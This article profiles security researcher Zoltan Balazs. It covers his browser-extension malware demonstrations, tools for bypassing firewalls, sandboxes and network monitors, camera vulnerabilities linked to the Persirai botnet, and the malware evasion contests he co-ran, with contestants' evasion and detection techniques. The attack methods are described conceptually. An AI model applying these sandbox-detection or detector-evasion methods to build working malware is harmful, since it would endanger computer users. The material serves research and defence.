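# Zoltan Balazs: security researcher and co-founder of the Machine Learning Security Evasion Competition

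## Career, roles and conference talks

Zoltan Balazs is a Hungarian computer security researcher who also goes by zh4ck. He was chief technology officer of MRG Effitas, a British company that tests antivirus products, and later became head of vulnerability research at CUJO AI, which sells security software for home networks. In 2019 he and Hyrum Anderson, a machine-learning security researcher, started the Machine Learning Security Evasion Competition (MLSEC), which ran every year until 2022. Contestants altered malware to make machine-learning models misclassify it. In later years they also did this with phishing pages (fake websites that collect passwords) and photographs.

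Balazs came to machine learning from the attacking side of computer security. A machine-learning detector learns from labelled examples, then scores how likely a file or page is to be malicious. Its developers can measure its accuracy on files that nobody has tampered with, but malware authors can try an evasion attack, which means changing an input so that a detector misjudges it while the input still does what it did before. This is easier with photographs, which still look the same to a person after a few pixels are altered. If an attacker changes the wrong byte in a program, the program crashes, and the file is useless even if it passes the detector. The abstract of a 2020 DEF CON talk, AI Village's *Machine Learning Security Evasion Competition 2020* (2020), pointed out that research on fooling image classifiers was common and research on fooling malware detectors was rarer. The difficulty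 of altering programs may be one reason. The contest needed someone with Balazs's background because people who take malware apart for a living have a good idea of what can change in a program without breaking it.

Most of the public facts about Balazs's career come from short conference speaker biographies. He probably supplied the text himself, since the wording changes little between 2014 and HITB's *Zoltan Balazs*, the entry for a 2023 security conference.

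### Finance and consulting

According to his biographies, Balazs spent about five years as an IT security expert in the financial industry and about two as a senior consultant at "one of the Big Four" accounting and consulting firms. The biographies don't name the firm, but he gave his job as security consultant at Deloitte Hungary on the opening slide of his February 2013 talk, *Zombie browsers, spiced with rootkit extensions*. They don't date either job, but he was at MRG Effitas by August 2014. If there were no gaps between these jobs, he started in finance in about 2006 or 2007.

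Balazs lists penetration testing first among his specialities. A penetration tester attacks a client's systems with permission and reports what worked so that the client can fix it. They agree beforehand on the scope, meaning what the tester may touch. Balazs told a reporter for SecurityWeek's *Bypassing Security Defenses* that his team once worked for a client with an unusually well-defended server. The server was out of scope, but the team discussed whether anyone could get into it. Balazs thought so but had no chance to prove it at the time. He returned to the question at DEF CON in 2014.

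According to the same 2013 slide, he taught at NetAkademia, a Hungarian IT training company, and belonged to gula.sh, a team that had finished as second runner-up in the 2012 finals of Cyberlympics, an international hacking competition. The slide lists five professional certificates. CUJO AI's *Zoltan Balazs*, his page on his present employer's site, lists ten and a master's degree. He seems to care most about the OSCE (Offensive Security Certified Expert), a qualification in breaking into systems. InfoconDB's *Zoltán Balázs*, an archive entry from his years at MRG Effitas, records that he had recently passed it and was "very proud of it".

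### MRG Effitas and antivirus testing

By August 2014 Balazs was chief technology officer at MRG Effitas. He still held the post in 2018, according to the speaker page of hsbp, a Budapest hackerspace.

*The real risks of the IoT security-nightmare*, Balazs's 2016 paper on home devices, ends with the company's account of its own history. Sveta Miladinov, an independent security researcher, formed the Malware Research Group in 2009, and Chris Pickard, who had experience designing test methods, joined that June. The group restructured in 2011 and took the name MRG Effitas. The company says it became the leading tester of products that protect browsers and online banking. Balazs had been demonstrating browser malware since 2012, so he was an obvious fit for the company.

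An antivirus company can choose the samples it tests its own product on, so buyers have little reason to trust the result. A testing company instead collects recent malware, runs it on computers with the competing products installed, and counts what each product stops and misses. A careful tester also counts the harmless programs each product blocks by mistake, because otherwise a product that blocked everything would come first. Besides testing products, MRG Effitas supplied malware samples to antivirus companies, so its staff routinely handled live malware.

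The job also requires some knowledge of how the products detect malware. The oldest method is signature detection, which recognises malware by patterns taken from known samples. It works well on files that have already been analysed, but poorly on files that an attacker has changed enough. Balazs later joked about a crude version of this method in *Residental Proxies ❤️ Amazon Fire TV Sticks*, a post for his next employer, CUJO AI. Amazon had tried to block piracy apps by their package names, which he compared to an antivirus program that catches virus.exe but misses the same file renamed totally_not_a_virus.exe. Real signatures are matched against a file's contents, so renaming the file is not enough to evade them, but an attacker can still change whatever the detector checks without changing the malware's behaviour.

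Other products run a suspicious program on an isolated computer, called a sandbox, and record what it does. Antivirus companies rely on sandboxes because they receive far more samples than people could examine by hand. *Evasive Malware Tricks* (Kolbitsch, 2017) describes how malware that detects the sandbox can hold back its malicious behaviour, so that the sandbox treats the file as harmless and releases it to the intended recipient. Machine-learning detectors are meant to do what neither method can, which is to judge a file nobody has seen before without running it.

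MLSEC resembles an antivirus test in which the contestants act as malware authors. In the first contest, they had to modify Windows malware to evade three machine-learning detectors without changing what the malware did.

### CUJO AI and home networks

Balazs had moved to CUJO AI by 2020. In June 2026 the company's site still listed him as Head of Vulnerability Research Lab, and in July the post about Fire TV Sticks was at the top of its blog. He very probably still holds the job in late 2026.

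CUJO AI sells to telecom operators, which offer the protection to their own broadband customers. Its software identifies the devices on a home network and blocks malicious traffic to and from them. The company counted 3.23 billion blocked threats in the six months from April to October 2024, or 12,473 a minute, according to its *Latest insights*. The count does not show how often the software was right. Since 2019, before the contests began to attack phishing detectors, CUJO AI has used machine learning to recognise phishing pages that nobody has reported yet.

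Owners generally cannot install antivirus software on a camera or a robot vacuum cleaner as they can on a laptop, so a company that wants to protect such devices has to judge them by their traffic. For the Fire TV post, for example, Balazs and his colleagues loaded piracy apps onto an Amazon Fire TV Stick and watched its connections. The stick had become a residential proxy, a device through which strangers route traffic so that it appears to come from an ordinary household. It was contacting eBay, Ticketmaster and Outlook, among other sites, and CUJO AI's product flagged suspicious traffic after only a few of the apps were on the device. In the company's data, Fire TV Sticks were the second-largest group of devices that behaved this way, behind an Android television box called the Superbox. Many of the apps also registered to start when the device restarts, and did nothing suspicious until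 then. Sandboxes for Android apps usually don't restart, as CUJO AI noted, so the apps' operators got past them without extra work.

Home devices also end up in botnets, networks of compromised devices that an attacker controls remotely, often to flood a website with traffic until it stops responding. Balazs found and disclosed a flaw in internet-connected cameras that a botnet called Persirai exploited. When many news sites reported on 7 February 2024 that three million smart toothbrushes had taken part in such an attack, he wrote a post for CUJO AI explaining that the story was false.

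### Talks at DEF CON and Hacktivity

DEF CON is a yearly hacker conference in Las Vegas. Hacktivity is a Hungarian counterpart that began in 2003 and draws around 500 people a year, according to the listing for *Hacktivity Conference & Expo 2026* (2026), though the organisers promised more than a thousand hackers in the newsletter that Hacktivity (2012) sent out before that year's meeting. Balazs's main talks at the two were these:

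- *Zombie Browsers*, Hacktivity, October 2012. Browser extensions that hand control of the browser to an attacker.
- *Bypass firewalls & application white lists & secure remote desktops under 20 seconds* (2014), DEF CON 22, 8 August 2014, and afterwards Hacktivity. How an attacker could reach a heavily protected server through an employee's computer.
- *Sandbox detection for the masses*, Hacktivity, 2015. New ways for a program to tell that it is running in a sandbox, and a tool for collecting data on how sandboxes work.
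- *Machine Learning Security Evasion Competition 2020*, AI Village (the part of DEF CON devoted to AI), 2020. The results of the first contest and the launch of the second.
- *Machine Learning Evasion Competition* (2020), Hacktivity, 2020. Both contests, with some of the participants' techniques and the new track for defenders.
- *How Not to IoT* (2025), DEF CON 33, 2025. Security mistakes in home devices.

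He often gave the same talk at more than one venue. In December 2015 he gave the sandbox talk again at Botconf, a conference on botnets (Balazs, 2015). His talks elsewhere covered a wider range of subjects. In 2017 he spoke at the Budapest hackerspace's camp on how to hide "browser 0-days", flaws in a browser that are still unknown to its maker, according to the hsbp programme. A year later he explained attacks on Ethereum smart contracts, which are programs that run on a blockchain.

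In his 2014 DEF CON talk, Balázs answered the question left over from the penetration test. In his scenario, the attacker has already infected an employee's workstation, but the valuable data is on a separate server. The employee sees only a picture of that server's screen. Logging in requires a second proof of identity besides the password. A whitelist on the server lets only approved programs start, and a firewall admits only the connection that carries the screen.

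He broke the problem into small pieces. The malware waits until the employee has logged in, so it doesn't need the second proof of identity, and then enters its program into the session as if the employee were typing. The whitelist allows a common office program, which can load further code that the whitelist does not check by default. A driver on the server then passes the attacker's traffic through the one connection that the firewall permits. Balazs wrote and released two tools, one to get a program across the screen session and one to get past the firewall. In November 2014 he posted links to them on his blog, Jump ESP, jump!, in *Bypass hardware firewalls* (2014), along with the slides and a recording from Hacktivity.

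Installing the driver requires administrator rights, which the employee in the scenario does not have, so the attacker needs another flaw in the server to get them. Balazs acknowledged this and therefore advised defenders to remove such flaws, watch for unfamiliar drivers, and use a firewall that checks whether traffic matches the connection's intended use. He told SecurityWeek that few companies had so many layers of protection, and that those that did were probably guarding "very expensive secrets". He still thought the layers worth having because they raise the attacker's costs, but added that "one should not believe that something is impossible to hack".

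Much of what Balázs has released is proof-of-concept code, written to show that an attack is possible rather than to carry it out on victims. The extensions behind *Zombie Browsers* are the clearest example. Such code differs from malware in its author's purpose, a distinction that is harder to maintain once anyone can download it. Balázs put a disclaimer near the start of his 2013 slides that restricted the material to test labs, though a disclaimer cannot stop a criminal. The usual defence of publishing is that criminals find such methods anyway, and that companies tend to fix flaws that someone has demonstrated on stage.

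### Contests and workshops

At Hacktivity in 2023, Balazs and his colleagues at CUJO AI organised SpeedHacking, a capture-the-flag contest in which players solve hacking puzzles and prove each solution by submitting a hidden piece of text. The prize was a PlayStation 5. He later built a challenge around home devices for another contest, the HoneyLab CyberQuest. He also developed a workshop on Matter, a common standard for smart-home devices, for DEF CON. While preparing it, he built a gadget called the IoTrain to catch visitors' attention.

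## Browser malware, tests of security products and insecure home devices

### Zombie Browser

Balazs wrote the Zombie Browser extensions in 2012, while he was a consultant at Deloitte Hungary. A browser extension is a small program added to a browser, for example to block advertisements. It usually has to read the pages the user opens, and it can often change them too. Because it runs inside the browser, it can read pages after the browser decrypts them and passwords before the browser encrypts them. A malicious extension therefore has access to nearly everything its user does online.

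He made versions for Firefox, Chrome and Safari. The Firefox version could do the most, according to Computerworld's *Researcher to demonstrate feature-rich malware that works as a browser extension* (2012). It could steal saved passwords, take pictures with the webcam, alter a bank's page to hide fraudulent transfers and, on Windows, download and run other programs. On Android, it could also report the phone's location. The Chrome version couldn't handle files yet because Balazs hadn't had time to add that feature, but a colleague had written a module that used victims' processors to crack passwords.

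The attacker controlled the extensions through a website. Each infected browser received instructions from the site and sent back the data it had collected, so together the browsers worked like a botnet. The extensions were hard to block. Balazs explained in The Register's *'Looming menace' of evil browser extensions to be demo'd this week* that a firewall on the computer detects only that the browser is communicating with the internet, which the firewall normally permits. A whitelist of approved programs doesn't help either, because it includes the browser.

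Two-factor login did not prevent the attack, because a website normally checks the password and the second proof of identity, such as a code from the user's phone, only at login. The site then gives the browser a session cookie, a piece of text that the browser sends back with every later request so that the user doesn't have to log in again for each page. An attacker who copies the cookie can send it too, and the site treats the attacker as someone who has already passed both checks.

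Balazs demonstrated this on Gmail. In his 2013 slides, he explained that he chose Google because other services lacked a second login step or sent their cookies unencrypted, which made attacking them "boring". Someone who took over a Google account could then reset the victim's passwords at other sites and install apps on the victim's phone.

The slides also described the attack's limits. The extension works only while the browser is open and has no more rights on the computer than the user has. The attacker also has to get it into the browser. In 2012 Firefox accepted extensions from any website, so an attacker only had to trick the user into installing one. Chrome accepted them only from Google's store, unless the attacker could already run programs on the computer. Balazs wanted Mozilla and Apple to adopt Google's rule. He also advised people to do their online banking in a separate operating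 system.

He thought the threat was growing quickly. According to TahawulTech, he told a Miami conference in October 2012 that only 10 malicious extensions had been known a year earlier and that 49 new ones had appeared since the start of 2012. These figures probably cover only Firefox. His slides from February 2013, which used Mozilla's data, listed five malicious Firefox extensions from 2004 to 2010, five more in 2011 and 56 in 2012. About 90% of malicious extensions existed to spam Facebook, so most of this growth was in nuisances rather than anything like Zombie Browser.

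His complaint about antivirus products was better supported. In February 2013, none of 40 antivirus engines recognised a malicious extension that dated from January 2011. Some companies added signatures for his own extension after he sent them the code, but he told Computerworld that he got past them again with simple changes. This is the usual weakness of signature detection, and MLSEC contestants later looked for a similar one in machine-learning detectors.

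Balazs published the source code on GitHub under a licence that let anyone reuse it. One objection is that this saved criminals the work of writing it. He answered that antivirus companies had received the code first and that he wanted to push them to take extensions seriously. The head start can't have helped much if a few edits were enough to defeat the new signatures. He also couldn't argue that criminals already had something as good, since the best example The Register could find was a fake Chrome game that had shown advertisements to more than 80,000 people. But his slides cite published demonstrations of similar attacks going back to 2003, so a capable criminal already had plenty to work from.

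Browser extensions were still a problem in August 2025, when Eshed and Gispan (2025) offered a four-hour workshop at DEF CON 33, *Inside the Threat*, on building proof-of-concept extensions that steal session cookies, passwords and keystrokes. The workshop also covered blind spots in the security tools that companies use to detect such extensions.

### Tools for testing firewalls, sandboxes and network monitors

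At MRG Effitas, Balazs wrote several tools that attacked security products. His driver for bypassing hardware firewalls, from his 2014 DEF CON talk, tested them by sending other traffic through the one connection they permit. He has since remarked that government hackers "later" used the idea in the espionage malware Duqu 2.0, but he put a question mark after "later", so he wasn't sure who had thought of it first.

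The sandbox tester he presented in 2015 helped show how easily malware could recognise a sandbox. The tool ran inside the sandbox like any other sample and collected details of the machine. A sandbox that looks nothing like an office computer is a poor one, however good its analysis is, because malware can recognise it.

IRONSQUIRREL came out of an argument between Balázs and companies that sold network monitors. According to Balázs (2017), in *How to hide your browser 0-days?*, he had claimed that a browser exploit could get past their monitors undetected, and the companies told him this was impossible. A browser exploit is code on a web page that takes advantage of a flaw in the visitor's browser.

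Most web traffic is encrypted, but an employer can set up its computers so that a monitor can decrypt and inspect the traffic. IRONSQUIRREL added a second layer of encryption inside the first, using Diffie-Hellman key agreement. The browser picks a secret number *a* and sends *g^a*, where *g* is a number both sides know. The server picks *b* and sends *g^b*. Each side then raises the value it received to the power of its own secret, and both get *g^(ab)*, which they use as the key. With the arithmetic used, it is impractical to work back from *g^a* to *a*, so a monitor that records both messages still can't compute the key. Balazs used a version based on elliptic curves because the ordinary one was too slow for a browser.

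It also defeated a common way of studying attacks, which is to record one and replay it to a test computer. The test browser picks a new secret each time, so it cannot decrypt the recorded data. Balazs acknowledged that a determined analyst could still recover the exploit from the computer's memory, but he thought the method could delay this by days, weeks or months.

The objection about helping criminals is harder to dismiss here. Balazs released a first demonstration in June 2015, and in August the security company FireEye described similar encryption in Angler, a kit that criminals used to infect website visitors. He maintained that Angler's developers had adopted his idea, though they may have thought of it themselves, since Diffie-Hellman dates from the 1970s. If he was right, publishing the idea helped criminals within about two months, and he later released a fuller version.

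He addressed this on a slide headed "Ethical dilemmas". He argued that neither offence nor defence is bad in itself, and he considered the FBI the good guys when they hack paedophiles. He also asked what would happen if defenders didn't prepare for such attacks. That is his best point, and he included advice on detecting and analysing the method. But his main example weakens the rest of his argument. In August 2016 someone tried to hack the iPhone of Ahmed Mansoor, a human rights activist in the United Arab Emirates. Researchers at Citizen Lab, a Canadian group that investigates spyware, analysed the exploit, and Apple fixed the flaw within days. Balazs concluded that IRONSQUIRREL could have stopped the exploit leaking. In that case other iPhone owners would have stayed vulnerable for longer, and the people spying on Mansoor would have kept their tool.

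### The camera and the Persirai botnet

In September 2015 Balazs bought a cheap internet-connected camera and described its flaws in *How I hacked my IP camera, and found this backdoor account* (2015). The camera came with a four-digit password and sent it unencrypted. It also had an undocumented login with a very weak password, which the owner couldn't change in the camera's settings. If someone changed it by other means, the old password came back at the next restart. Balazs called this a backdoor and noted that other people had found it before him.

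Balazs himself found a command injection flaw in the camera's settings for uploading pictures to a file server. His uploads kept failing, and he traced the problem to a special character in his password. The camera copied the password into a list of commands and then ran the list, so anyone who could change the settings could run their own commands on the camera and take full control of it.

Balazs didn't name the camera model because he wanted to contact someone about the problems first, but he warned that many other cameras seemed to share them. Readers identified it from the photograph as an Eminent EM6220, which he would neither confirm nor deny, and one complained that the post was far from responsible disclosure. Within a week, Lodge (2015), in *Hacking the Aldi IP CCTV Camera (part 2)*, found the same flaw in a camera from the supermarket chain Aldi and credited it to "Z". Lodge also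 found that the Aldi camera had opened a path through the home router on its own, letting strangers reach it from the internet.

An attacker had to log in to the camera's settings before using Balazs's flaw, but other people found ways around the login. Amit Serper and Yoav Orot of the security company Cybereason found camera flaws two years before they published them, according to Cybereason's *Zero-day exploits could turn hundreds of thousands of IP cameras*. After the company published the details in December 2016, Serper told eWeek, for its article *Researchers Find Security Flaws in IoT Cameras From Sony, Others*, that two of the flaws exposed the camera's password however complex it was, and that finding them had taken about six hours.

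On 8 March 2017, another researcher, Pierre Kim (2017), described a password leak in more than 1,250 camera models, including the EM6220, in *Multiple vulnerabilities found in Wireless IP Camera (P2P) WIFICAM cameras*. He showed that an attacker could take over a camera without knowing its password by combining the leak with the upload flaw, for which he cited Balazs and Lodge. He published a working exploit without first contacting any manufacturers.

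Criminals took less than six weeks to exploit Kim's disclosure. On 16 April a monitoring team at the Chinese company Qihoo 360 saw a sudden rise in scanning for such cameras, which 360 Netlab's *New Threat Report* traced to the disclosure. The antivirus company Trend Micro (2017) named the botnet Persirai. An infected camera attacked other cameras and flooded websites with traffic on command. The malware also disabled the scripts it had used to get in, to keep rival attackers out. It ran only in memory, so restarting the camera removed it but left the camera vulnerable again.

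A second post, Trend Micro (2017), from June, listed the three flaws Persirai used: a password leak, the upload flaw and a separate flaw from 2014. The botnet's request for the password, as 360 Netlab recorded it, looks more like the one in MITRE's *CVE-2017-5674* (2017), the official record of a leak, than the one in Kim's exploit. That record refers to Cybereason's research. So it was probably Serper and Orot who found how to get the password, Balazs who found how to use it to control the camera, and Kim who showed everyone how well such flaws worked together. The claim in Balazs's biographies that Persirai exploited a flaw he found and disclosed is true, although his flaw wouldn't have been enough without the password leak.

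The number of cameras is another matter. According to his biography at HITB, Persirai was "running on" about 600,000 of them. The other published figures are much lower:

| Figure | What it counts | Source |
|---|---|---|
| 43,621 | Infected devices seen from mainland China, April 2017 | 360 Netlab |
| About 50,000 | Addresses scanning for new victims each day, April 2017 | 360 Netlab |
| About 120,000 | Vulnerable cameras visible from the internet, 26 April 2017 | Trend Micro |
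| 120,000 | Cameras "expected to be infected soon", 11 May 2017 | Update to Balazs's camera post |
| 185,000 | Vulnerable cameras visible from the internet, March 2017 | Kim |
| About 600,000 | Cameras Persirai ran on, undated | HITB |

Only 360 Netlab's figures are counts of infections. Trend Micro and Kim used Shodan, a search engine for internet-connected devices, to count cameras that an attacker could infect. In June, Trend Micro added that Persirai had infected 64% of the cameras the company tracked. That would be about 77,000 cameras if the share held for all 120,000. Even that may be too high, because SC Magazine's *Persirai is tops among four families of IoT camera botnets* gives the 64% as a share of only the infected cameras.

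The biography Balazs was still using in 2023 gives no source for its figure of 600,000 infected cameras. A range of about 50,000 to 120,000 fits the evidence much better, and his own post from May 2017 is closer to the truth. The number of vulnerable cameras could be larger, because Shodan misses those behind a home router, and Balazs had found that strangers could reach many of them through the manufacturer's cloud service. But this would not show that more cameras were infected.

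### Toothbrushes, vacuum cleaners and television sticks

Balazs was more careful with another botnet figure. On 30 January 2024 the Swiss newspaper Aargauer Zeitung described an attack by three million hacked toothbrushes, according to SecurityWeek's *Were 3 Million Toothbrushes Really Used for a DDoS Attack?*, and a week later the technology press was covering the story widely. 404 Media's *The Viral Smart Toothbrush Botnet Story Is Not Real* reported that the newspaper's source was the security company Fortinet, whose researchers had never observed a botnet that targeted toothbrushes. Fortinet called the scenario hypothetical, but the newspaper replied that Fortinet had approved the text.

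Balazs's CUJO AI post, *The Story About Three Million Toothbrushes Used in a DDoS Attack*, explained why people in security had doubted the story from the start. Most smart toothbrushes have only Bluetooth, so they can connect to a nearby phone but can't send traffic to a website. A few have Wi-Fi, but they were among the rarest devices in CUJO AI's data on more than two billion. Many newer devices also don't accept outside connections, so an attacker would have to plant the malware at the factory or in an update. Balazs conceded that this was possible in theory, but argued that botnets are businesses and that criminals have no good reason to go to such trouble when so many cameras are easier to infect.

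He was even more critical of the advice that news sites gave their readers. He said frequent updates wouldn't stop a malicious update, and he knew of no documented case of anyone getting malware from a public USB charger. He agreed that households need a firewall but thought their internet provider should supply it. CUJO AI sells such firewalls to internet providers, so he was not neutral on this point.

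Balazs gave a main-stage talk about real home devices, *How Not to IoT*, at DEF CON 33 in August 2025. It covered doorbells, vacuum cleaners, television boxes and cameras, according to his summary. In his abstract, he described devices that send the owner's Wi-Fi password to the cloud unencrypted, and others that reveal the administrator's password before anyone has logged in. Some Android devices misreport their Android version and come with malware already installed. One home alarm used a fixed encryption key that anyone could find in the manual. He still considered command injection "the king of IoT threats", ten years after he had found it in his camera.

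Balazs also gave a workshop on Matter, a smart-home standard that lets devices from different manufacturers work with the same app. He wrote that it was the first such standard he could get excited about. He wanted to demonstrate it with a model railway, but an enthusiast told him that this would take three months and about $1,000. He recounted in CUJO AI's *Building the IoTrain* that he instead bought a toy train for about $25 and wired it so that visitors could start and stop it through Matter.

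In the Fire TV study of 2026, piracy apps had turned the Fire TV Stick in CUJO AI's laboratory into a residential proxy. According to the post, viewers don't pay for the servers that stream the pirated films and sport. The money comes from the proxy's customers, who pay to send their traffic through the viewers' homes. Other households knowingly rent out their connections for a monthly fee, and may not realise that this breaks their internet provider's terms. Balazs expected Amazon's blocking of piracy apps to drive people to cheap television boxes from unknown makers, which can be worse because the malware may already be in the operating system.

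The customers include ticket resellers and people who buy likes on TikTok. According to CUJO AI, "more and more AI companies" also use residential proxies to get around websites' protections against scraping, the automated copying of their pages. There are no company names or figures in the post to support this. Residential proxies are useful for scraping because a website can block a data centre's addresses without losing many readers, while blocking household addresses would turn away its own visitors.

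## The malware evasion contest, 2019 to 2021

### How the contest began

In late October 2018, Balazs gave a talk about MRG Effitas's research at a conference on testing antivirus products fairly. Hyrum Anderson of Endgame, an American security company, approached him afterwards about holding a contest in evading machine-learning detectors. Balazs recalls in MRG Effitas's *Machine learning evasion contest* that he loved the idea. Anderson's team supplied the models, MRG Effitas hosted the malware, and Balazs built the website where contestants would submit their altered files. He started on it the day after Christmas and was still changing the code when he left for DEF CON in August 2019, where Anderson announced the contest.

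Endgame, which sold its own machine-learning detector, justified the contest in its announcement, now online as Elastic's *Machine Learning Static Evasion Competition*. It argued that security shouldn't depend on secrecy and that defenders benefit from knowing how an attacker might alter a file. It also conceded that real attackers more often change their malware's source code than edit the finished program. Contestants had only the finished program, so the contest probably understated what a malware author can do.

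### One entry, step by step

Contestants received 50 Windows malware files, all of which the models detected. They altered the files, for example by adding data that the program never uses, and uploaded each one to Balazs's site. Each model scored the uploaded file without running it. A contestant evaded a model if the file scored below that model's threshold.

A sandbox from the malware analysis company VMRay then runs the altered file and records its indicators of compromise. These are traces malware leaves, such as new files or connections to an attacker's server. The entry counts only if the traces match those of the original. The contestant gets one point for each model the file evades, so the maximum in 2019, with 50 files and three models, was 150 points.

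Without the sandbox check, a contestant could win by deleting the malicious code. The check isn't perfect. Some malware suppresses its malicious behaviour when it detects a sandbox, as Balazs knew from his earlier sandbox tester, and some leaves different traces each time it runs. For the 2020 contest, he picked samples that left the same traces on every run.

The check also makes malware harder to alter than images, because the altered program still has to work. Many detectors add another difficulty by judging a file on features computed from it, such as its size, the libraries it uses and the text it contains. *Against All Odds* (Quiring, Pirch and colleagues, 2020) explains that an attacker may know which features to change but not how to build a working program with those changes.

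Most contestants got round the problem by leaving the working code alone and adding material that Windows ignores but that affects the models' results. Some of the 2019 malware still stopped working when contestants added new sections to it. A year later, a software library for adding sections broke every malware file that Ceschin, Botacin and colleagues tried it on (*No Need to Teach New Tricks to Old Malware*, 2020).

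### 2019: three open models

The first contest was white-box, meaning contestants could download and study the three models. The first was MalConv, a neural network that read a file's raw bytes. The second was a variant of MalConv that could count only evidence that a file was malicious. The third used decision trees to classify files by their features. All three were trained on EMBER, a public dataset describing about a million Windows programs.

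Endgame warned that none of these models was fit for production. It had set their thresholds low enough to detect all 50 samples, and as a result the two neural networks also flagged more than half of all harmless files. The tree model flagged fewer than 5 in 1,000. No company could sell a detector with as many false positives as the neural networks had, but their low thresholds made them harder to evade, because a malware file had to look less suspicious than most harmless files to get past either one.

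About 70 people registered, and 11 of them evaded at least one model. For the first three weeks, Balazs's site rejected valid files and accepted broken ones, and some contestants believed for days that they had the maximum score. William Fleshman won by reaching 150 points on 28 August, a few hours before another contestant reached the same score. Fabrício Ceschin and Marcus Botacin, two doctoral students in Brazil, also evaded all three models. *All You Need to Know to Win a Cybersecurity Adversarial Machine Learning* (2021), their slides, lists the year as a draw for first place. The organisers wrote in the abstract of the 2020 talk for AI Village that finding one general method against all three models was "not that hard".

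Contestants mainly added data to the end of the file, added sections copied from harmless programs, or packed the malware. A packed program is compressed or encrypted and unpacks itself when it runs. Packing often made the malware easier to detect. When Ceschin and Botacin packed malware that wasn't already packed, the tree model's detection rate rose from 67% to 88%. The model had apparently learned to treat packing itself as a sign of malware. Several commercial machine-learning engines also flagged the Windows calculator after Balazs packed it.

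### 2020: hidden models and the wrong winner

By 2020 Balazs was at CUJO AI and Anderson was at Microsoft, and their new employers backed the second contest. Microsoft (2020) announced two main changes. The attack became black-box, so contestants learned only whether a model classified a file as malicious, and a new defender track let people submit detectors for others to attack. A detector had to flag at most 1% of harmless files, catch at least 90% of ordinary malware, and classify each file within five seconds.

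Only two entries qualified. In CUJO AI's *Machine Learning Security Evasion Competition 2020 Results and Behind the Scenes* (2020), Balazs wrote that the organisers were lucky to get even those, since companies sell such models for real money. The organisers added a third model, trained on EMBER, and gave everyone a copy, so only the other two were hidden. If contestants tied, the one who had used fewer queries won, which made people noticeably more cautious about submitting files.

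About 60 people registered, and five evaded at least one model. The models checked files 5,654 times. Hiding the models probably explains part of the fall from 11 successful contestants to five, but the models were also better. Ceschin and Botacin began by adding random data and text from harmless programs, as they had in 2019, but scored only 44 of 150 points.

They reached 150 on 6 September by putting the malware inside a new program that resembled a harmless one, and encoding it so that the models couldn't recognise it. In the last hours Ryan Reeves overtook them with fewer queries, and the organisers concluded that he had won. When Reeves sent in his solution, Balazs was amazed at how simple it was. Balazs then discovered that while fixing a small bug he had introduced a larger one, and that for the last five days the site had accepted every altered file as working malware, even if it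 crashed.

The correction made Ceschin and Botacin the winners. It also moved another contestant from third place to second, a change he reported in Embrace The Red's *Participating in the Microsoft Machine Learning Security Evasion Competition*. He had about 48 evasions before the night the contest ended and 84 after it, but Ceschin and colleagues list only 47 for second place. Nearly all the evasions he added that night were probably broken files, so scoring by the models alone would have given him almost twice the score he deserved.

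The winners used 741 queries for their 150 evasions, or 4.94 each. In their paper, they describe this as fewer than five queries "per sample", but there were only 50 samples, so they used about 15 per sample. They also had an advantage because one of the hidden models was their own entry in the defender track, which left only one they knew nothing about. Balazs declined to call this luck and advised future attackers to enter a defence too.

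### The VirusTotal trial

Balazs also tested whether such changes affected commercial antivirus products. He uploaded four versions of each of the contest's first ten malware files to VirusTotal, a website that scans files with dozens of antivirus engines.

| Version of the ten files | Average detection | Drop in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| Original malware | 79% | – |
| Ceschin and Botacin's winning versions | 62% | 17 |
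| Originals with sections of meaningless data added | 65% | 14 |
| Originals in a self-extracting archive | 53% | 26 |

The archive came from an ordinary compression program and beat the versions that had won the contest. Balazs chose it to confuse products that inspect files on their way into a network without running them. An antivirus program on the receiving computer could still detect the malware when the archive was unpacked, so the drop to 53% overstates the danger to people who use one.

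He acknowledged the trial's limits and pointed readers to an explanation of why VirusTotal is a poor way to compare antivirus products. None of the changes hid the malware from every engine, and some engines flagged an altered file after missing the original. Ten files is also a very small sample. But Ceschin and colleagues also saw detection fall when they submitted all 50 of their altered files. They looked more closely at five products that claimed to use machine learning. Even for the file whose overall detection fell least, three of the five caught the original but missed the altered version.

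### PEberus, the winning defence of 2020

Erwin Quiring and colleagues at the Technische Universität Braunschweig in Germany had built PEberus, the detector that Ceschin and Botacin knew nothing about. It combined several detectors and flagged a file as malicious if any of them did, so an attacker had to get a single file past all of them.

Some parts of PEberus checked for signs of tampering and flagged files with data in gaps that are normally empty, an unusually large amount of data at the end, or identical sections. Four models trained on EMBER checked for malware, ignoring features that an attacker can easily fake, such as the file's timestamp. Another part matched signatures of well-known malware families. PEberus also stored data on the files it had flagged and rejected later ones that closely resembled them, which hinders an attacker who tries one small variation after another.

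One part of the defence was a model that attackers could not evade by adding content to malware. It counted short patterns of bytes, and its score *f* was monotonic, meaning that if file *y* contains every pattern at least as often as file *x* does, then *f(y) ≥ f(x)*. Adding harmless material can only increase the counts, so it can never lower the score. However, such a model cannot use any pattern as evidence that a file is harmless, and it generally detects malware less well. Quiring and colleagues used it only as an extra line of defence.

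Of the altered files that evaded at least one model and still worked, 23% evaded PEberus, 58% evaded Ceschin and Botacin's detector, and 94% evaded the organisers' EMBER model. PEberus was the best of the three, but it did not stop the best attackers. Ceschin and Botacin got all 50 files past it, because it never ran the files and so could not detect the encoded malware inside them. Its designers had left out behaviour analysis because of the five-second limit, but recommended adding it in future.

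An alternative is to train a detector on examples of evasion. Ceschin and colleagues tried this by adding 594 altered files from the 2019 contest to their model's training data. The retrained model caught all their own 2020 attacks, all of which the original had missed, but it also flagged 78.54% of harmless Windows programs, up from 0.1%. Their altered malware had the features of ordinary software, so the model could not learn to reject it without also rejecting harmless programs.

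### 2021: no perfect score

The third contest was the largest, with more than 120 people registered. A new phishing track for people with no experience of malware helped attract them. Balazs said in CUJO AI's *Machine Learning Security Evasion Competition 2021 Calls for Researchers and Practitioners* (2021) that there were probably "only a handful" of experts in both machine learning and security. Microsoft, a co-organiser, reported in *Attack AI systems in Machine Learning Evasion Competition* (2021) that 25 of the 28 organisations it surveyed lacked the right tools to secure their AI systems.

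Contestants in the malware track faced six detectors, so the maximum score was 300 points (50 × 6). The organisers had also banned programs that write the original malware to disk and run it from there, as the 2020 winners' program had done. Ceschin and Botacin won again, with 196 points, and also won the defender track.

The official results, CUJO AI's *Announcing the Winners of the 2021 MLSEC* (2021), credit them with "1 query per two model evasions", based on 600 queries, six models and 196 evasions. If each query submitted one file to all six models, the rate would instead be about three queries per evasion (600 ÷ 196). The quoted rate is correct only if the 600 counts each file once per model. They would then have submitted 100 files (600 ÷ 6), with about two evasions per file (196 ÷ 100). Their own slides give the less favorable figure of 3.06 queries per evasion.

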